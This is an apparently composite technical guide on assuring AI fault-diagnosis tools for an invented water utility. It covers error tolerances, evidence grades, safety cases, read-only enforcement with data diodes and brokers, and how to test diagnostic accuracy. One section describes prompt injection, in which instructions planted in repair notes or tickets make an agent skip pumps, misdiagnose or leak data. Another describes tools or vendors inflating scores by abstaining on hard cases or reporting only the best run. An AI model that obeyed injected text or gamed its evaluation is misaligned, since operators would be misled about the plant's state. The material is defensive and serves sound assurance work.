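Measured against the 10,400 yearly assessments, the same tolerance is about 0.001%, so an error rate in a vendor's brochure means little until the vendor states what it is a percentage of. The tolerable rate also depends on the number of alerts. If the tool raised 10 false alerts a year instead of 104, it would make 48 recommendations, and about 0.2% of them could be harmful without exceeding the tolerance. A tool that raises more false alerts needs a lower rate of harm per recommendation, because operators act on it more often.

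The 0.07% figure is based on reading the company's limit as a long-run average. If harmful switches occur independently at that rate, about 26% of decades will still contain two or more. A company that wants a 95% chance of at most one harmful switch in a given decade needs a rate of about 0.025%.

The budget doesn't cover the two faults a year that the tool misses, which need their own limit. Without one, a supplier could meet the target by making the tool raise fewer alerts. Hawkins and colleagues warn more generally that relying too heavily on one measure tends to produce systems that pass their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways.

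### Comparing the tool with current practice

Pumps run without AI also fail, and Hawkins and colleagues list the existing system's performance as one source of acceptance criteria, alongside standards and the views of people who know the setting. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators accept that a failure may be tolerable if the safety benefit demonstrably outweighs it. In their example, a machine that takes over hazardous work in a glove box might damage the containment but spares the operators a dose of radiation.

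Suppose the invented company's staff find 30 of the 40 yearly faults in time without the tool, and one missed fault in 100 cuts off a district. The ten missed faults then cause 0.1 district outages a year, or one every ten years. With the tool, the company misses two faults a year, which cause 0.02 outages. But if the tool also made all the harmful switches it is allowed, it would add 0.1 outages a year, bringing the total to 0.12. Assuming the two kinds of failure are equally bad, the company would be slightly worse off than without the tool, even though it had met its target.

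But the comparison also has to include the bad switches that staff make today. If they make one every 20 years, current practice causes 0.15 failures a year, and there would be fewer with the tool. The company needs its own records of past switches to settle this, and it should look for them before installing the tool, while it can still observe the old practice.

An average can also hide poor performance in the conditions that matter most. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that expected performance is a weak guide in high-stakes operations because rare situations can account for most of the harm. A tool that outperforms the staff in an ordinary week might do worse than them in a drought, when several pumps are running hard and few standbys are free. The company should compare the two separately for such periods, or exclude those periods from the claim.

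### Sorting changes by consequence, reversibility and time

A single error rate for every kind of change would be too strict for some and too lax for others. The nuclear regulators sort AI uses by how much a failure would matter and how autonomous the system is. Where failure could seriously affect safety, they want a robust process for verifying the output before it takes effect. If there isn't time to verify it, either the AI has to work properly or something more dependable has to contain its failure.

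Their scheme doesn't sort changes by reversibility, which matters a good deal for pumps and pipes. Dai and colleagues come closer with six measures of autonomy, which include how quickly an action takes effect, how people can override it, and how far it constrains what anyone can do later. The table applies these ideas to four changes at the invented company.

| Change | Plausible worst result | Can staff reverse it? | Time to intervene |
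|---|---|---|---|
| Bring an inspection forward | A wasted visit | Nothing to reverse | Days |
| Switch pumps where others share the load | A brief dip in pressure | Yes, within minutes | Minutes |
| Switch to the only standby on a main | Contaminated water or a burst main | The switch, but not the damage | Seconds to minutes |
| Service all pumps less often | More breakdowns across the network | The schedule, but not the wear | Months, with few early signs |

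The last row is easy to put in the wrong class because it looks like office work. The nuclear regulators describe a similar case, in which an AI system analyses maintenance data for a turbine and identifies work that the plant could skip. No single recommendation would look dangerous, but less maintenance could lead to more turbine trips, then more reactor trips, and so more demands on the reactor's safety systems.

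### How much evidence each change needs

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence by the setting in which researchers obtained it.

| Grade | Setting | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| E0: Concept | A design or proposal | That the design is feasible |
| E1: Benchmark | Public or constructed data, including deliberately injected faults | Which method is more accurate, but not how it handles natural failures |
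| E2: Production replay | Records of real incidents, examined afterwards | Accuracy on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3: Deployment or user study | Live use, a user study, or a live trial without action | That people use the system, but not that results improved |
| E4: Controlled outcome | A forward-looking comparison in live operation | Whether service recovered, and what side effects followed |

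They also arrange the test settings as a ladder. It begins with fixed data and replay, in which testers run the system on recorded data whose outcome they already know. Next come a sandbox and shadow mode, in which the system runs on live data and staff record its outputs without acting on them. At the top is a canary trial, in which operators apply a change to a small part of the infrastructure and watch the result before going further. They allow no claim to go beyond the highest rung tested. If the water company has replayed five years of records, it can state how many past faults the tool would have found, but not that the tool makes the supply safer.

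The grade applies to the component that the researchers tested. A data collector may have run in production for years, but a language model that interprets its data is still at E2 if they have tested its diagnoses only on past incidents.

Strong evidence is scarce for the systems with the most authority. Twelve of the 22 systems in the survey reach E3, mostly for advice or investigation, and neither of the two that can make changes has E4 evidence. The only E4 result Zhao and colleagues found anywhere in the literature is for Narya, an older cloud system without a language model. Narya predicts failures and applies preventive measures from a short, fixed list. Its developers compared outcomes over fifteen months. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting the same way, with actions that are frequent, reversible and automatically testable.

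The grades record the evaluation setting but indicate little about the amount or quality of the evidence. Nissist, one of the two systems that can make changes, is graded E3 based on 20 engineers and five incidents, while a replay of more than 100,000 incidents is graded E2. An assessor should therefore ask for the number of cases along with the grade.

For the invented company, E2 evidence could reasonably support advice to bring an inspection forward, since a mistake wastes one visit. Switches where other pumps share the load would need a period in shadow mode first. A switch to the only standby on a main would also need an independent check of the standby. It should not become automatic without E4 evidence from less critical pumps. Replay can't support less frequent servicing, because all the records come from pumps that fitters serviced on the old schedule. The company would have to try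 the new schedule on a few pumps and compare them with the rest for a year or more, even though the tool only gives advice.

Demanding too much evidence also has drawbacks. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners, including some from telecoms and energy, about AI in software engineering. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a mismatch between an AI system's authority and the assurance behind it produces either danger or needless friction.

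### Putting the argument together

Engineers often draw an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that breaks a top claim into smaller claims until each is supported by a specific piece of evidence. Hawkins recommends keeping the argument about risk separate from the argument about confidence, which covers questions such as whether the testers were competent, because mixing them makes the main point hard to find.

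The top claim in a fragment for the invented company is the one about harmful switches. The argument is that a switch does harm if the standby can't deliver, the operator stops the wrong pump, or the main can't absorb the disturbance. The company therefore needs a smaller claim for each.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded challenge | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standby can deliver | Monthly test runs | A valve could seize between tests | Change the procedure: confirm the standby's flow before stopping the first pump |
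| The operator stops the right pump | An audit of sensor labels | A contractor could swap sensors later | Repeat the check after each repair and keep the records |
| The main can absorb the switch | Pressure calculations for each site | Demand may exceed the calculated range | Monitor demand and suspend the advice above a set limit |

The tool's score of 38 faults out of 40 doesn't appear here because it supports a different claim, about missed faults. The first challenge also changed how operators make the switch, and that change probably improves safety more than another month of testing the model would.

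### AMLAS, for the machine-learning part

The case still has to explain why anyone should trust the model's output. AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, covers this in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete worked case for a pedestrian-detection component in an emergency braking system, reports that the method produces 34 items of evidence.

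The second stage is the hardest to do well, because the team can't measure "safe" directly on a model and has to translate the need into something measurable. For example, "find worn bearings in time" might become "flag at least 95% of bearing faults two weeks before failure, on every pump model, including when one sensor is noisy". The data must then be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough to support that requirement. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%). A pump model trained almost entirely on one manufacturer's pumps would have the same weakness.

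AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, so if the company has chosen the wrong tolerance, the method will still help the company meet it. AMLAS focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, so it fits a weekly fault score much better than a language-model agent. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as its example.

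### The paperwork problem

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The best-known failure is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that its safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, has criticised safety cases more generally. According to Hawkins's summary, she objects that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, often after the design is finished, and produce a document that nobody uses.

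The same dispute has arisen over AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced models, discusses Ryan Greenblatt's objection that such cases worsen people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The paper argues that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, but acknowledges that early examples for AI may not do this.

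Supporters and critics of safety cases can both cite the Nimrod inquiry, because Haddon-Cave also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper care would have saved the aircraft. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject the objection that people only write them at the end, but they find the concern about confirmation bias credible.

As a remedy, Hawkins would have the authors challenge their own argument at every level before they build the next one. They record each serious challenge and respond by rebutting it, changing the system, adding evidence, setting an operating condition or arranging monitoring. They keep the challenges on file after answering them, and an independent reviewer examines the result. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives a reason not to leave everything to outside reviewers, who usually arrive periodically and late. It also proposes a counter-case,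 a full argument that the top claim is false.

Recording challenges can also become a formality. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that without a systematic process, the search for challenges can be superficial and biased. People writing an assurance case can also list weak objections that are easy to dismiss, so *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls for a written reason whenever someone dismisses a challenge. Quantifying confidence in the argument does not currently solve these problems. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any such technique gives trustworthy results in practice.

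Hawkins demonstrates the method on a simplified infusion pump. This shows that people can follow the method, but not that it catches more errors than the old way. The method is still worth the modest effort for the water company, provided the reviewer doesn't answer to the project's manager and has access to the maintenance log. In the counter-case, the reviewer might argue that the tool will cause a harmful switch within a year, and start by listing the standbys that have missed their monthly test.

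## Making sure that a read-only system only reads

The assurance case for a tool at levels L0 to L2 usually includes a claim that the tool can't change the plant. An *observation-only system* can read operational data and report on it but has no means of changing the plant or service. Vendors and project teams often call a product read-only because they intend it to be used that way, or because its screens have no control buttons. An assessor can't tell from either reason what would happen if the software sent a command because it malfunctioned or an attacker took it over.

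Labels are unreliable even for security equipment. Waterfall Security's *Data Diodes vs. Unidirectional Gateways Guide* (2025) warns that some vendors sell software-only products as "unidirectional gateways", although NIST's definition requires hardware that passes data one way. Waterfall sells the hardware kind, so it has a commercial interest in the distinction, but a buyer can check a product by asking which physical component blocks the return path.

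The read-only label is least informative where one interface both reads and writes. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a service mesh, the software layer that carries traffic between the parts of a cloud service. Engineers use the same mesh interfaces to inspect routes and to change them, so a connection made for diagnosis could also redirect live traffic. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface to experimental equipment at a US X-ray facility. It gives an agent eleven tools, five of which change the equipment or its work queue. The interface has no approval step because its developers expect the agent's own software to supply one, so an agent without that step would operate the hardware without review.

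Telling the model in its prompt not to make changes is the easiest safeguard to add, but Du and colleagues don't count it as a boundary because the model may misinterpret or misapply the instruction.

### Four ways to enforce it

One way to make sure that an AI tool only reads is a data diode, a device that lets data through in one direction. According to *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, it does so by physically disconnecting either the transmit or the receive connection. A second method is to push data out of the control network into a separate store, which the tool then queries. The third is a broker, a program between the tool and the live system that accepts only listed queries. The fourth is an account with read-only permission.

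| Method | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data diode | Every command and reply on that path, whatever the software does | Other paths into the plant; leaks in the permitted direction; losses the sender never learns of |
| Separate store | Queries to live equipment; a standing connection from the tool into the plant | The copying link, if it accepts replies; out-of-date copies |
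| Broker | Unlisted commands, bad parameters, too many queries | Mistakes in the list; faults in the broker; load from permitted queries |
| Read-only account | Writes through software that checks the account | Permissions that someone later widens; other credentials on the machine; controllers that don't check who is asking |

Operators can combine these. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, 2026 guidance from the UK's cyber security agency and its partners abroad, recommends copying the historian's readings one way into a buffer network between the plant and the office. Office systems then query the copy. The guidance also recommends that the plant's side open every connection, so that no port there needs to accept connections from outside. Data can still flow back into the plant over such a connection, because most network protocols carry replies.

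For high-threat sites, the NCSC suggests hardware such as a diode, because nobody can restore the return path by misconfiguring a device. The operator may also be able to keep a diode link running during a cyberattack while cutting the site's other connections. The NCSC advises against installing a diode in each direction and joining the two with software, which brings back two-way traffic.

A broker suits tools that need live answers. Zhao and colleagues propose that it check parameters, remove secrets, record where each answer came from and limit the number of queries. Du and colleagues consider a gateway in the control system the most robust place for the boundary. Their gateway would expose a named list of readings, read-only by default, and its restrictions would apply to every agent or script that connects through it. An account alone is the weakest method in older plants, where some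 controllers accept commands from any device that can reach them.

The invented water company assesses each pump once a week, so its tool doesn't need live queries. A copy of the historian sent through a diode would be enough. An L2 agent could search the same copy along with the repair records.

### Testing the enforcement

The testers first list every credential the tool holds, or could find on its machine, and every connection to and from the tool. The NCSC warns that network diagrams may omit an unsecured radio link and that supplied products may contain undocumented devices. The list should also include the vendor's support connection, because a data diode can't carry remote access (OT Security Notes, 2026) and a vendor who needs it will use another route.

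Next, the testers attempt writes from the tool's own machine, account and network segment. An administrator's laptop has different permissions, so a test from there proves little. The testers first use the tool's normal interface, then a short script that opens its own connection, because an agent that can run code could do the same. They should also send the commands without going through the model. If the model declines to send a command, they can't tell whether the network would have blocked it.

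A blocked write is evidence of protection only if the command would otherwise have worked. The testers should therefore send the command from an authorised workstation first, confirm that a test pump responds, and then repeat it from the tool's position. Without the first step, a mistyped address could be mistaken for a successful block. The testers should also record which component refused the command. If the account's permissions were the only barrier, a single change to them would remove the protection.

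NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) advises testers to take care that load and penetration tests don't disturb the live process, and to include operators in the assessment team. The water company could test on a spare controller and a pump already out of service.

Reading can also do damage. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* reports that active scanning has interrupted processes and locked up devices in production facilities. The alternative is to listen to existing traffic without sending queries, and OPSWAT sells equipment for this. A worked example in the joint guidance from CISA and its partners caps network load at 80% of bandwidth while the AI tool collects data.

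For a tool that queries live equipment, testers can repeat the heaviest permitted query on a test controller, measure how much the controller slows down, and set the broker's limit well below the load that slows it. The limit matters most for agents, since Zhao and colleagues list resource-heavy scans and repeated loops among agents' typical failures. Testers should also compare settings and counters before and after a query, because some counters reset when a program reads them.

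The last test is to disconnect the tool. Du and colleagues describe a program for running experiments that has an agent in a chat panel but works fully without the agent. Without the tool, staff at the water company would miss more faults, but the pumps should keep running, the alarms should still sound, and engineers should still be able to diagnose a fault. The company fails this test if it has cancelled its site visits because the tool works so well, even though the tool has no connection to the pumps.

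### How an observation-only tool still affects the plant

Enforcement stops the tool from switching a pump by itself, but an operator who believes a wrong diagnosis can still switch the pump. CISA warns that a plausible but fabricated answer can lead to unsafe operating conditions or damaged equipment. Du and colleagues recommend keeping separate records of the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorised action and the verified recovery, which would help the company trace a wrong pump change to the step that caused it.

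False alarms also take up operators' attention. The tool raises about two a week, which a maintenance planner could handle easily, but an operator dealing with a burst main has less time for them. CISA would ideally have such a tool monitored on existing control-room screens. This saves operators from watching a second display, but it puts a maintenance tool next to urgent alarms. The water company could send routine alerts to the maintenance desk and send the control room only those about pumps without a working standby.

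A diode does not prevent leaks, because sensitive data leave in the direction it permits. CISA prioritizes protecting engineering records such as network diagrams, asset inventories and control logic, which stay useful to attackers for years. Pressure and flow readings go out of date faster, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them. The pump tool needs only vibration, temperature and a pump number, so the company can replace site names with codes and withhold the network diagrams. It can also forbid the vendor to train on the data.

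### Text that carries instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the material it analyses as one stream of text, and it doesn't reliably distinguish them. It can therefore follow a sentence in a log or a repair ticket as if it were an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. Zhao and colleagues warn that such text can manipulate an agent's choice of tools, and they would treat all operational data as untrusted input and isolate it from the agent's instructions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) also lists tampered operational evidence as a threat. A predictive model doesn't follow written instructions, but it still scores false readings as if they were true.

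At the water company, contractors write repair notes and customers' complaints go into tickets, so people with no access to the control room can write text that an agent will read. The NCSC recommends accepting only data with the expected structure and values. This works well for a vibration reading, but a repair note can pass any format check and still contain an instruction. Filters for suspicious wording will catch some of these instructions and miss others.

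The company should assume that some injected instructions will get through, and should limit what they can do. If the read-only boundary holds, an injected instruction can't switch a pump on or off. It could still make the agent skip a pump, blame the wrong part, or copy sensitive data into an outgoing message. Blocking all network connections except approved ones makes it harder to send data out. To guard against skipped pumps and wrong diagnoses, a separate program can check that the agent covered every pump and that the readings it cites exist.

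### When the data stop and the tool keeps running

An agent can keep filing reports after its data feed has frozen. Du and colleagues propose monitoring evidence collection separately from whether the program is running. They also distinguish a search that finds nothing from a missing instrument, denied access and failed collection. An empty error log suggests there were no errors only if the system that fills it was working. Incomplete data can also create false suspicion. Zhao and colleagues note that well-instrumented components can look more suspicious simply because they produce more evidence.

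Diodes make lost data harder to notice, because no acknowledgement returns to the sender. OPSWAT advises planning for buffering and integrity checks. The receiving side can detect gaps if the sender numbers its messages and sends a regular signal even when it has nothing to report. The sensor or its controller should add the time stamp, because a stamp from the copying software would make an old reading look new. A vibration value that repeats to the last decimal place may also be old, since real vibration varies.

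The water company can't rely on noticing that the alerts have stopped. It normally gets 142 a year, or 2.7 a week. If they arrive independently at that rate, about 6.5% of weeks, or three or four a year, will have none even when nothing is wrong. Two quiet weeks in a row would be suspicious, because the chance of that is about 0.4%. But if the feed fails at a single station with ten pumps, which normally produces about seven alerts a year, the silence could last for months before it looked odd.

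When readings are missing or old, the tool doesn't have enough evidence for a diagnosis or recommendation and should *abstain* from giving one. The weekly report would then list the pumps that the tool couldn't assess, instead of repeating last week's healthy scores. To test this, engineers can unplug one sensor on a test pump, freeze the value of another and delay a third, then measure how long it takes for a person to learn of each fault.

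### What strict separation costs

Copied data arrive late. An hour's delay makes no difference to a weekly assessment, but it could make advice on a pressure loss in progress useless.

An agent confined to a fixed copy of the data also cannot request data that nobody thought to copy. Zhao and colleagues cite comparisons in live services that attribute much of an agent's advantage to gathering more evidence, rather than to reasoning better about the same evidence. Such an agent may therefore do little better than a cheaper predictive model.

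Du and colleagues describe an example from the X-ray facility's particle accelerator, where some measurements come too fast to store continuously. To trace an unwanted 60 Hz motion of the beam, an agent configured and fired a data-acquisition trigger, then searched the recordings. It found a pattern across one family of magnets and one power supply well above the others. Staff have scheduled that power supply for inspection. An agent behind a data diode would have had to ask a person to fire the trigger.

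An observation-only tool also cannot run a test to confirm that a repair worked. If it diagnosed a worn bearing, the best check is to run the pump after the repair and see whether the vibration has fallen, but only a person can start the pump. The water company can make this test run part of every repair and record when it happens, so that the tool can find the readings from it. This adds little work, and strict separation suits the weekly tool well.

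The choice is harder for an investigating agent. Zhao and colleagues treat tests as a separate class between reading and writing, so the company could let a broker offer the agent a few, such as running a standby for five minutes. But starting a standby changes the plant, however briefly. An agent that can run such tests is no longer observation-only, and the company would need the evidence for L3 if an operator approves each test, or for L4 if nobody does.

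## Testing whether the diagnosis is right

A tool that can't control the pumps can still misdiagnose them. To get figures such as 38 faults found and 104 false alerts, the invented water company has to run the tool on past readings and compare its output with what was actually wrong with each pump. For old faults, the company may not be sure what was wrong.

### Establishing the true cause of past faults

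A repair log records what fitters did, which doesn't always show what caused the fault. "Replaced bearing, pump 14" could mean that the bearing was worn, that a misaligned shaft had worn it out, or that a fitter replaced a sound bearing because that was quicker than investigating. Testers therefore need to define "cause" before they label anything. Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on. In their example, a new release of a payment service fills up memory, payments slow down, checkouts retry, and the extra traffic slows everything further. The release is the root cause, even though restarting a machine would partly relieve the slowdown. By the same definition, the misaligned shaft is the root cause of the pump fault if someone could have aligned it.

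Two engineers should label each fault independently, using the inspection report and the readings but not the tool's answer. A high rate of agreement between them can be misleading, because much of it may be due to chance. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that diagnose cloud software, two reviewers checked 500 reconstructed causal paths and agreed on 97.4% of them. But each reviewer accepted nearly 97% of the paths, so they would have agreed on about 94% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.59.

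Missed faults are harder to find than false alerts. If the company opens only the pumps the tool flags, it will discover every false alert but learn of a missed fault only when the pump breaks down. It should also inspect a random sample of the pumps the tool does not flag. Otherwise the figure of 40 faults a year may be too low, and the estimated detection rate too high.

### Keeping the test data separate

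Suppose a developer shuffles five years of weekly readings and sets a fifth aside for testing. A bearing that takes ten weeks to fail contributes ten similar readings, most of which end up in the training data, so the model can do well on the test just by recognising a pump it was trained on. The test readings should instead be later than the training readings and come from stations that are not in the training data.

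This uses up data quickly. The company has records of about 200 faults from five years. If it holds back the last year and a fifth of its stations, only about eight faults come from both that year and those stations. It can repeat the test with a different fifth of the stations each time, retraining the model on the rest, until it has tested the model on all 40 of the last year's faults.

The company should also report results by site. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) tests 16 diagnostic methods on 11 cloud subsystems and argues that a lead in the pooled score doesn't show which systems a method leads on. The water company's score of 38 out of 40 could mean that all 36 faults at its modern stations were diagnosed correctly, but only two of the four at its oldest ones.

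### Replaying a fault as it unfolded

The records that testers use for replay can easily include information that was not yet in the system at the time being replayed. For example, a fitter inspects a pump on Monday, types "bearing worn" on Thursday and dates the note Monday. If the testers select records by that date, the tool receives the answer three days early. They need to know when each record reached the system, and they should restore the original value of any reading that someone corrected later.

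The testers then set the clock to a past date, give the tool only the records that had arrived by then, save its answer, and move the clock forward a week. The first week in which the tool identifies the fault shows how much warning the company would have had. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which concerns failures in the work of AI agents, also distinguishes explaining a complete record from detecting a problem live, because a cause may not be recognisable when it occurs.

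Choosing which weeks to replay also relies on hindsight. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested diagnostic agents on 90 cloud faults and told every agent which period contained the fault. That fairly tests whether an agent can find the faulty component, but not whether it would have noticed anything wrong without being told. The water company should therefore replay all 10,400 assessments in a year, including the uneventful ones.

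Hints given to an agent can also affect its test results. Bi and colleagues withheld the type of fault because it would reveal the answer. Flow-of-Action, a published agent, had received the fault type in its original evaluation. In one case that Bi and colleagues traced, the agent didn't have this hint, followed a generic procedure that doesn't include reading the logs, and blamed the wrong service.

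Testers should replay each case several times if the tool is a language-model agent. Bi and colleagues ran the coding agent Codex three times on the same 90 cases. It scored 62%, 69% and 76% with GPT-6 Luna, a mid-tier model, and between 86.7% and 87.8% in all three runs with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. A vendor who ran Luna three times and reported only the best result would overstate its average score by seven points.

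### Scoring detection, location and cause

A diagnosis answers several questions, and a tool can answer some correctly and others incorrectly. Suppose the invented company's engineers check its 40 faults and get these results.

| Question | Correct (invented) | What an error leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: is something wrong with this pump? | 38 of 40 | The pump fails without warning |
| Location: which part is faulty? | 34 of those 38 | A fitter opens the motor and finds nothing |
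| Cause: why did the part fail? | 27 of those 34 | The new bearing wears out like the old one |

The tool detects 95% of the 40 faults but fully explains only 27 of them, or about two thirds. The company can decide to switch to the standby pump knowing only that this one is failing, but to repair it, the company also needs to know the location and cause of the fault.

Evaluations should score the time a fault began separately, because it shows which recent change to suspect. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) points out that the published evaluations of Flow-of-Action and another agent, mABC, score the location and type of a fault but not its onset.

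The testers also have to decide what counts as a match. Bi and colleagues accept an answer that is more specific than the label, so "drive-end bearing" would count where the engineers wrote "bearing". *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) warns that scoring answers by textual similarity can hide partly incorrect diagnoses. "Worn bearing on pump 14" and "worn bearing on pump 41" are almost identical as text, but the fitter would go to a different pump for each.

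Every score should be compared with that of a simple baseline. If 24 of the company's 40 faults are in bearings, a tool that always outputs "bearing" locates 60% of the faults correctly.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

The company's tool detects 95% of faults and raises a false alert in 1% of healthy assessments. These rates are less reassuring than they sound because faults are rare. Counting one assessment per fault, the year has 40 faulty assessments and 10,360 healthy ones.

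- True alerts: 95% of 40 = 38
- False alerts: 1% of 10,360 ≈ 104
- Share of alerts that are right: 38 ÷ (38 + 104) ≈ 27%

Better detection would barely help, because finding all 40 faults would raise the share of correct alerts only to 28%. For 80% of alerts to be correct, the tool could raise at most one false alert for every four true ones, or 9.5 false alerts a year. That is a false-alert rate of about 0.09% (9.5 ÷ 10,360), roughly an eleventh of the present rate.

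The same tool looks very different when faults are more common.

| Where the tool runs | Assessments with a fault | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| A test set with equal numbers of faulty and healthy cases | 50% | 99% |
| Old pumps with five times as many faults | 1.9% | 65% |
| The company's 200 pumps | 0.38% | 27% |

A vendor who tested on the balanced set could therefore truthfully report that 99% of alerts were right. The buyer should ask for the false-alert rate in ordinary weeks, then use its own number of faults to calculate what share of alerts would be right.

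The company could reduce false alerts by waiting for a second alert the following week. If false alerts were independent from week to week, this would reduce the rate from 1% to 0.01%, or about one a year. But a loose sensor will probably still be loose the next week, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting also shortens the warning by a week. The company can measure both effects in the replay.

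### Confidence and abstention

If the tool attaches a reliable probability to each diagnosis, staff can check the doubtful ones more carefully. A tool is *calibrated* if about 80% of the diagnoses it gives 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Testers check this by grouping the replayed diagnoses by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. If the tool gave 30 diagnoses 90% confidence and only 18 were right, its accuracy at that level was 60%, so it was overconfident.

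A calibrated tool can still be useless. At the water company, a tool that gave every alert a 27% chance of being right would be calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which pump to look at first. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where a right diagnosis counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The squared gap for a wrong diagnosis is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%.

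Sometimes the data isn't enough to identify the cause, and the tool should abstain. To test this, the company needs cases where "insufficient evidence" is the correct answer. Bi and colleagues dropped 56 of the 542 cases they screened because neither an AI judge nor an automatic check found evidence of the fault in the data. Excluding such cases makes sense when comparing diagnostic methods, but a test of abstention needs them. The company can also create some by deleting the one vibration reading that revealed a fault. Before the replay, engineers should decide whether each case contains enough evidence and, if not, what is missing. They could then award marks as follows.

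| | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | "Insufficient evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is sufficient | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| The evidence is insufficient | −4, as a lucky guess | −4 | +1 if the tool identifies what is missing, otherwise 0 |

The penalty determines how confident the tool should be before it answers. When the evidence is sufficient and the penalty is 4, a tool that is right with probability *p* scores *p* − 4(1 − *p*) marks on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 80%. With a penalty of 1, the threshold would be 50%. A company should choose the penalty according to how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than asking an engineer.

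Vendors can also make a tool look accurate by having it abstain on hard cases. Suppose one tool diagnoses all of 100 faults and gets 80 right, including 39 of the easiest 40. A second tool attempts only those 40 and gets 38 right. The second tool's accuracy is 95% against the first's 80%, even though it did slightly worse on the faults both attempted. Testers should report the share of cases each tool attempted along with its accuracy, and compare tools at the same share, for example on the 40 diagnoses about which each is most confident.

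Unfinished runs can have the same effect by accident. With GPT-6 Luna, mABC answered 47 of Bi and colleagues' 90 cases and got 10 right, which is 21% of the cases it answered but 11% of the total. Bi and colleagues use the lower figure because they score a missing answer as zero. This stops an agent from raising its score by skipping hard cases, but it also scores a justified abstention the same as a wrong answer.

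### How well current models diagnose cloud faults

Scores on public benchmarks have risen quickly. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on software failures, and the best, Claude 3.5, solved 11.34% of the cases, even with an agent designed for the task. In Bi and colleagues' October 2026 tests, which include 14 OpenRCA cases, Codex ranked the right component first in 87.0% of cases with GPT-6.1 Sol and 86.7% with GPT-6 Astra.

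The program around the model also made a large difference. On three mid-tier models, setups that left the reasoning to the model averaged 65% to 77%, while published agents that prescribed some of the investigation steps averaged 16% to 53%. Bi and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that the prescribed steps caused the lower scores.

Accuracy falls when the question is more demanding. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat naming a faulty service as only the first step. They built 500 cases from deliberately injected faults. Because they knew each cause, they could trace its effects forward to the symptom and label every step. They then tested 11 leading models.

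| What the model had to get right | Average share of cases |
|---|---|
| At least one faulty service | 76.0% |
| A faulty service, with a verified causal path from it to the symptom | 61.5% |
| The exact set of root causes | 20.7% |

In about a fifth of the cases where a model named a correct service, it did not connect that service to the symptom by a verified path. The drop to 20.7% matters most when a fault has several causes, because an operator who repairs only one may see the fault return. Bi and colleagues report scores of about 87%. However, all but three of their 90 cases have a single labelled cause, and a case counts as solved if the first answer is right, so these scores don't show that newer models have closed this gap.

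Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger model improves the answer more than the explanation. When they replaced Qwen3.5-plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same research agent, ThinkDepth.ai, the share of correctly identified services rose from 79.2% to 90.0%. They also scored the agent's proposed causal links from 0 to 1, penalising both missing and invented links. In the correctly solved cases, that score rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. Newer models may do better, so a buyer should ask for a score on causal paths as well as the headline accuracy.

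### Why injected faults are easier than natural ones

Researchers inject faults, for instance by overloading a processor or cutting a connection, so that they know the cause. But Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* that in most cases in existing datasets, the faulty service also shows the most prominent symptom. They wrote a deliberately crude program that counts alerts and picks the service with the most as the cause. On one set of faults in a train-ticketing system, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 67% for a published method.

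They then built a harder benchmark by injecting 9,152 faults into the ticketing system and keeping the 1,430 that noticeably affected users. Eleven advanced data-driven methods averaged 21% accuracy, and the best reached 37%. Lu and colleagues tested language-model agents on 500 of the same 1,430 cases, and one agent, ThinkDepth.ai with Sonnet, got 90.0% right. Weaker models still did worse when more steps separated the fault from the alarm. The accuracy of the coding agent Claude Code, running on the Qwen model, fell from 89.5% at two steps to 57.1% at five.

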